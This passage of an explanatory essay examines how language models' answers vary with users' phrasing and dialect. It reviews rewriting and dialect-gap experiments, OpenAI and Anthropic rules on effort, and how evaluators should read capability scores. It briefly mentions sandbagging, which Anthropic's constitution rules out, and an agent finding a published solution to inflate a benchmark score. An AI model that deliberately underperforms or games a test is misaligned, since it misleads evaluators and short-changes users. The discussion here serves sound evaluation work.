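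For the first remedy, Claude rewrote the training messages in a terse style and in a formal one. In the paper's example, a polite request for help with a trip to Paris becomes "paris next month. flights hotels?" The researchers trained separate models on each set of messages and on all three sets together:

| Training messages | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original messages to human agents | Baseline |
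| Terse rewrites only | −2.6% |
| Formal rewrites only | −1.8% |
| All three sets | +2.9% |

Training the model on the terse messages alone made it worse, even though they were meant to resemble what people type to chatbots. Zhang and Yu conclude that a model needs training on a range of styles, not just one.

That conclusion is plausible, but the combined set should also be about three times as large, and the experiment had no single-style set of that size for comparison. The published style scores also seem inconsistent. For grammar, the terse rewrites scored 15.8% below the originals and the formal ones 56.9% above. An equal mix of all three sets should therefore average (0 − 15.8 + 56.9) / 3 = 13.7% above the originals, but the paper reports 35.3%. Either the mix contained far more formal messages than the description implies, or one of the figures is wrong.

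The gain is also small in absolute terms. The paper reports percentages relative to a baseline it doesn't publish, but with 1,357 test messages, a 2.9% gain is at most about 38 more correct answers.

The other remedy rewrote customers' messages before the model read them, without changing the model. Messages that scored above 2 out of 5 for grammar, politeness and vocabulary went through unchanged. Claude rewrote the rest, matching each to a style drawn at random from the messages to human agents. Accuracy fell by 1.9%, or at most about 26 messages. The paper gives no significance test for this fall, so the result is better evidence that rewriting didn't help than that it did harm.

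### How a rewrite loses meaning

Zhang and Yu suspect that rewriting removed subtle clues to what customers wanted. Their Paris example shows how this could happen. The original customer wanted to plan "a trip" and find "good flight and hotel options". Claude changed these to "a vacation" and "the best deals" in the formal version, even though its instructions were to keep the meaning and add nothing. Someone travelling for work might want a flight that arrives before a meeting, but the rewritten message reads as a request for a cheap holiday.

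Information theory gives a general limit on what rewriting can do. Let Y be what the customer wants, M the original message and R the rewrite. If the rewriter sees only M, then

I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much a text reduces uncertainty about Y. A rewrite can make information easier for a model to use, but it can't recover a fact that the customer left out. It can only guess, and the guess then looks like something the customer wrote.

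Rewriting a user's message can still help when a model struggles with the original wording, and it has raised scores on some benchmark questions. A developer who does this should give the model both the original and the rewrite so that no information is lost. If a necessary fact is missing, asking the user for it is better than relying on either version. Users can catch misreadings by asking the model to restate a messy question and correcting the restatement before it answers.

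### Remedies for dialect gaps

Developers can also add instructions that apply to every conversation. Zhou, Wan and colleagues tested several on general knowledge questions in Standard American English and African American English. These are the percentages that GPT-4 answered correctly:

| Added instruction | Standard English | African American English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 | 71.8 | 10.7 |
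| Answer as an expert teacher | 83.8 | 75.9 | 7.9 |
| Consider the cultural context | 81.9 | 74.5 | 7.4 |
| Recognise the dialect | 81.7 | 74.8 | 6.9 |
| Attend to readability | 82.3 | 72.4 | 9.9 |
| Combination | 83.6 | 78.8 | 4.8 |

The size of the gap is a poor way to choose between these instructions. Telling GPT-4 to recognise the dialect narrowed the gap by 3.8 points, but 0.8 of that came from worse answers in Standard English. The teacher instruction narrowed it by 2.8 points but improved answers for both groups, and dialect speakers gained more from it than from any other single instruction. It also doesn't require guessing who is asking, whereas the cultural instruction included information about race, which a developer would have to collect or infer.

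The readability instruction mostly changed the explanations. It made those for dialect questions harder to read, lowering their Flesch score from 48.5 to 41.2. This brought them closer to the explanations for Standard English questions, which isn't necessarily an improvement.

The combination also helped GPT-3.5, whose gap fell from 6.8 points to 2.9. Both models are now old, and Zhou, Wan and colleagues warn that models can have trouble following several instructions at once, so a developer would need to repeat the test on a current model.

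Their data suggest another remedy that they didn't test, which is to have the model answer each question several times and take the most common answer. When GPT-4 answered each of 100 questions ten times, its answers varied more in the dialect than in Standard English, and its average accuracy was lower (76% against 88%). Taking the most common answer would correct occasional mistakes, but it would reinforce an error that the model makes most of the time.

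### Letting users correct the guess

If a model adapts to a user's apparent education or expertise, the user needs a way to find out when the guess is wrong. Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that showed users the traits probes had inferred about them and let them change the settings. Probes are often wrong about real users, so such a display is more useful for catching mistakes than as a reliable profile. More simply, a model can state its assumption, as in "I've assumed you haven't used Python before."

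Current practice may be moving the other way. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its *Model Spec*, the public document that describes how its models should behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises several new pages on context. Under these pages, GPT should use past conversations to adjust its replies without overgeneralising or overriding the details of a request, and should work the information in silently or naturally where it can. Silent adjustment makes conversation smoother but wrong guesses harder to notice.

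### What the developers' rules promise

OpenAI removed most of the detailed style rules from its new *Model Spec* so that style could follow users' preferences more closely, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). On substance, the spec warns against "a model that privately decides what someone 'really' wants". For example, GPT may point out that a user could regret an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as the user's decision. By the same reasoning, a model shouldn't treat its guess that a casual writer wants a thin answer as the writer's choice.

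Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so offer little guidance on difficult cases. A question like "Just quickly, is this mole anything to worry about?" is difficult because the user has asked for a quick answer but probably doesn't want an incomplete one.

The rules on effort are less specific. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care, one of the five values, as including "doing work people can rely on". The Verge reported that under an earlier version of the Model Spec, from February 2025, ChatGPT should give the same factual answer however a user phrases the question.

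Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out its intentions for Claude, requires Claude to help "to the best of its ability" or make clear where it falls short. The passage, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, rules out "deceptively sandbagging" a response. Claude doesn't have to explain why it is declining part of a task. In August 2026, OpenAI added a related section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

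Anthropic's rule suits cases where a model knowingly does less than it could. It protects users less when the model misreads their odd phrasing or copies a bug from their pasted code, because the model may not notice that its answer falls short.

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always follow the rules. OpenAI's production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick), and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* contains a similar warning. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) scored the later GPT-5 models in the mid-to-high 80s for adherence, but they ran their tests in March, before the latest revision. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* proposes that developers report results for each behaviour separately, or explain why they didn't test it. To report on a promise of equal answers, a developer would publish its model's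 accuracy for each style of prompt.

### What should stay the same

There are good reasons to give different people different answers. A short reply saves time, and a reader who doesn't know the jargon needs plainer words. Longer replies also cost more money. Releasebot lists OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra at $5 per million output tokens. At that price, a service that sends a million replies a day would pay $7,500 a day if the replies averaged 1,500 tokens, and $1,500 if they averaged 300.

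On 29 October 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering for people on the Free and Go plans, but left the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged. The release note doesn't mention any effect on accuracy. Free and Go users may even be better off if the shorter answers contain everything they need.

A false answer doesn't help the reader even if its style suits them, so a reasonable minimum is that every version of an answer should be equally accurate and contain what the reader needs in order to act on it. Vocabulary, length, examples and tone can then vary. In the mole example, every version should include the advice to see a doctor if the mole is changing, bleeding, uneven or more than one colour. That advice is short enough to fit in a quick, casual answer.

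A simple calculation helps decide what else to include. Let p be the chance that the reader needs a point and doesn't know it, L the loss if the answer omits it, and c the cost of reading it. The point is worth including if

p · L > c.

Suppose a sentence takes five seconds to read. If leaving it out would waste an hour for each reader who needs it, it is worth including when more than about 0.14% of readers need it. If those readers could get the same information with a one-minute follow-up question, the threshold rises to about 8%. A guess about readers' expertise can reasonably decide whether to explain a term, but it rarely justifies leaving out a serious warning. This calculation treats each sentence separately, though, and a long list of unlikely risks can make readers miss the one that matters.

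A strict minimum can also be patronising if a model insists on a full explanation when someone clearly asks for a one-word guess. Models should let people waive completeness explicitly, but should not infer a waiver from slang or typos. OpenAI's rules already contain a distinction that would work here. Mowshowitz explains that users can override "user-level" principles only by saying so, while context alone can override weaker "guidelines". Tone and length should be guidelines, and completeness on important points should be a user-level principle. If the user asks for a guess, the model should label it as one.

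### Why a score is a lower bound

Evaluators who want to know what a model is capable of have a different problem from users who want one good answer. A model may fail a test because it lacks an ability or because the prompt didn't bring the ability out. Let S(r) be its true average accuracy with prompts in style r, and C the best average accuracy it could reach with any prompt that contains the same information. Then

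S(r) ≤ C

for every style r. GPT-4's first score in African American English, for example, might have looked like the limit of its ability on those questions, but different instructions raised it by seven points. The higher score is a lower bound too, since a better prompt might raise it again.

Best-effort answers matter most when evaluators want to show that a model can't do something, such as help with a dangerous task. A low score with one casual prompt is weak evidence of that. The evidence is stronger if the model still fails after evaluators have tried clear wording, worked examples, high effort, suitable tools and several attempts. But to judge the service that casual users receive, evaluators should use the score from the casual prompt rather than the best score from a carefully designed one.

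A model's score can be higher than the ability it is meant to measure. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 40%. An agent that finds the published solution to a programming task gets credit for a problem it didn't solve. An evaluator has to remove the gains from guessing and from found solutions before treating the score as a lower bound on ability.

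Trying many prompts creates another problem, because the best one may have scored highest by luck. Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 75%, and an evaluator tests each on a separate random set of 500 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points, and the highest of the ten will average about 78%. The evaluator can avoid this inflation by choosing the best prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

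Counting a question as solved if any of the ten prompts produced the right answer would be a bigger mistake. Random guessing among four options would produce at least one right answer in ten attempts on about 94% of questions (1 − 0.75¹⁰).

If a developer comparing two models spends weeks improving the prompts for its own model and gives a rival's model a single standard prompt, its own model will probably score much closer to its limit than the rival's will. The difference between the scores then partly measures the work that went into the prompts. To compare abilities, evaluators should give each model the same number of prompt variants, attempts and tokens, and use the prompt that works best for each.
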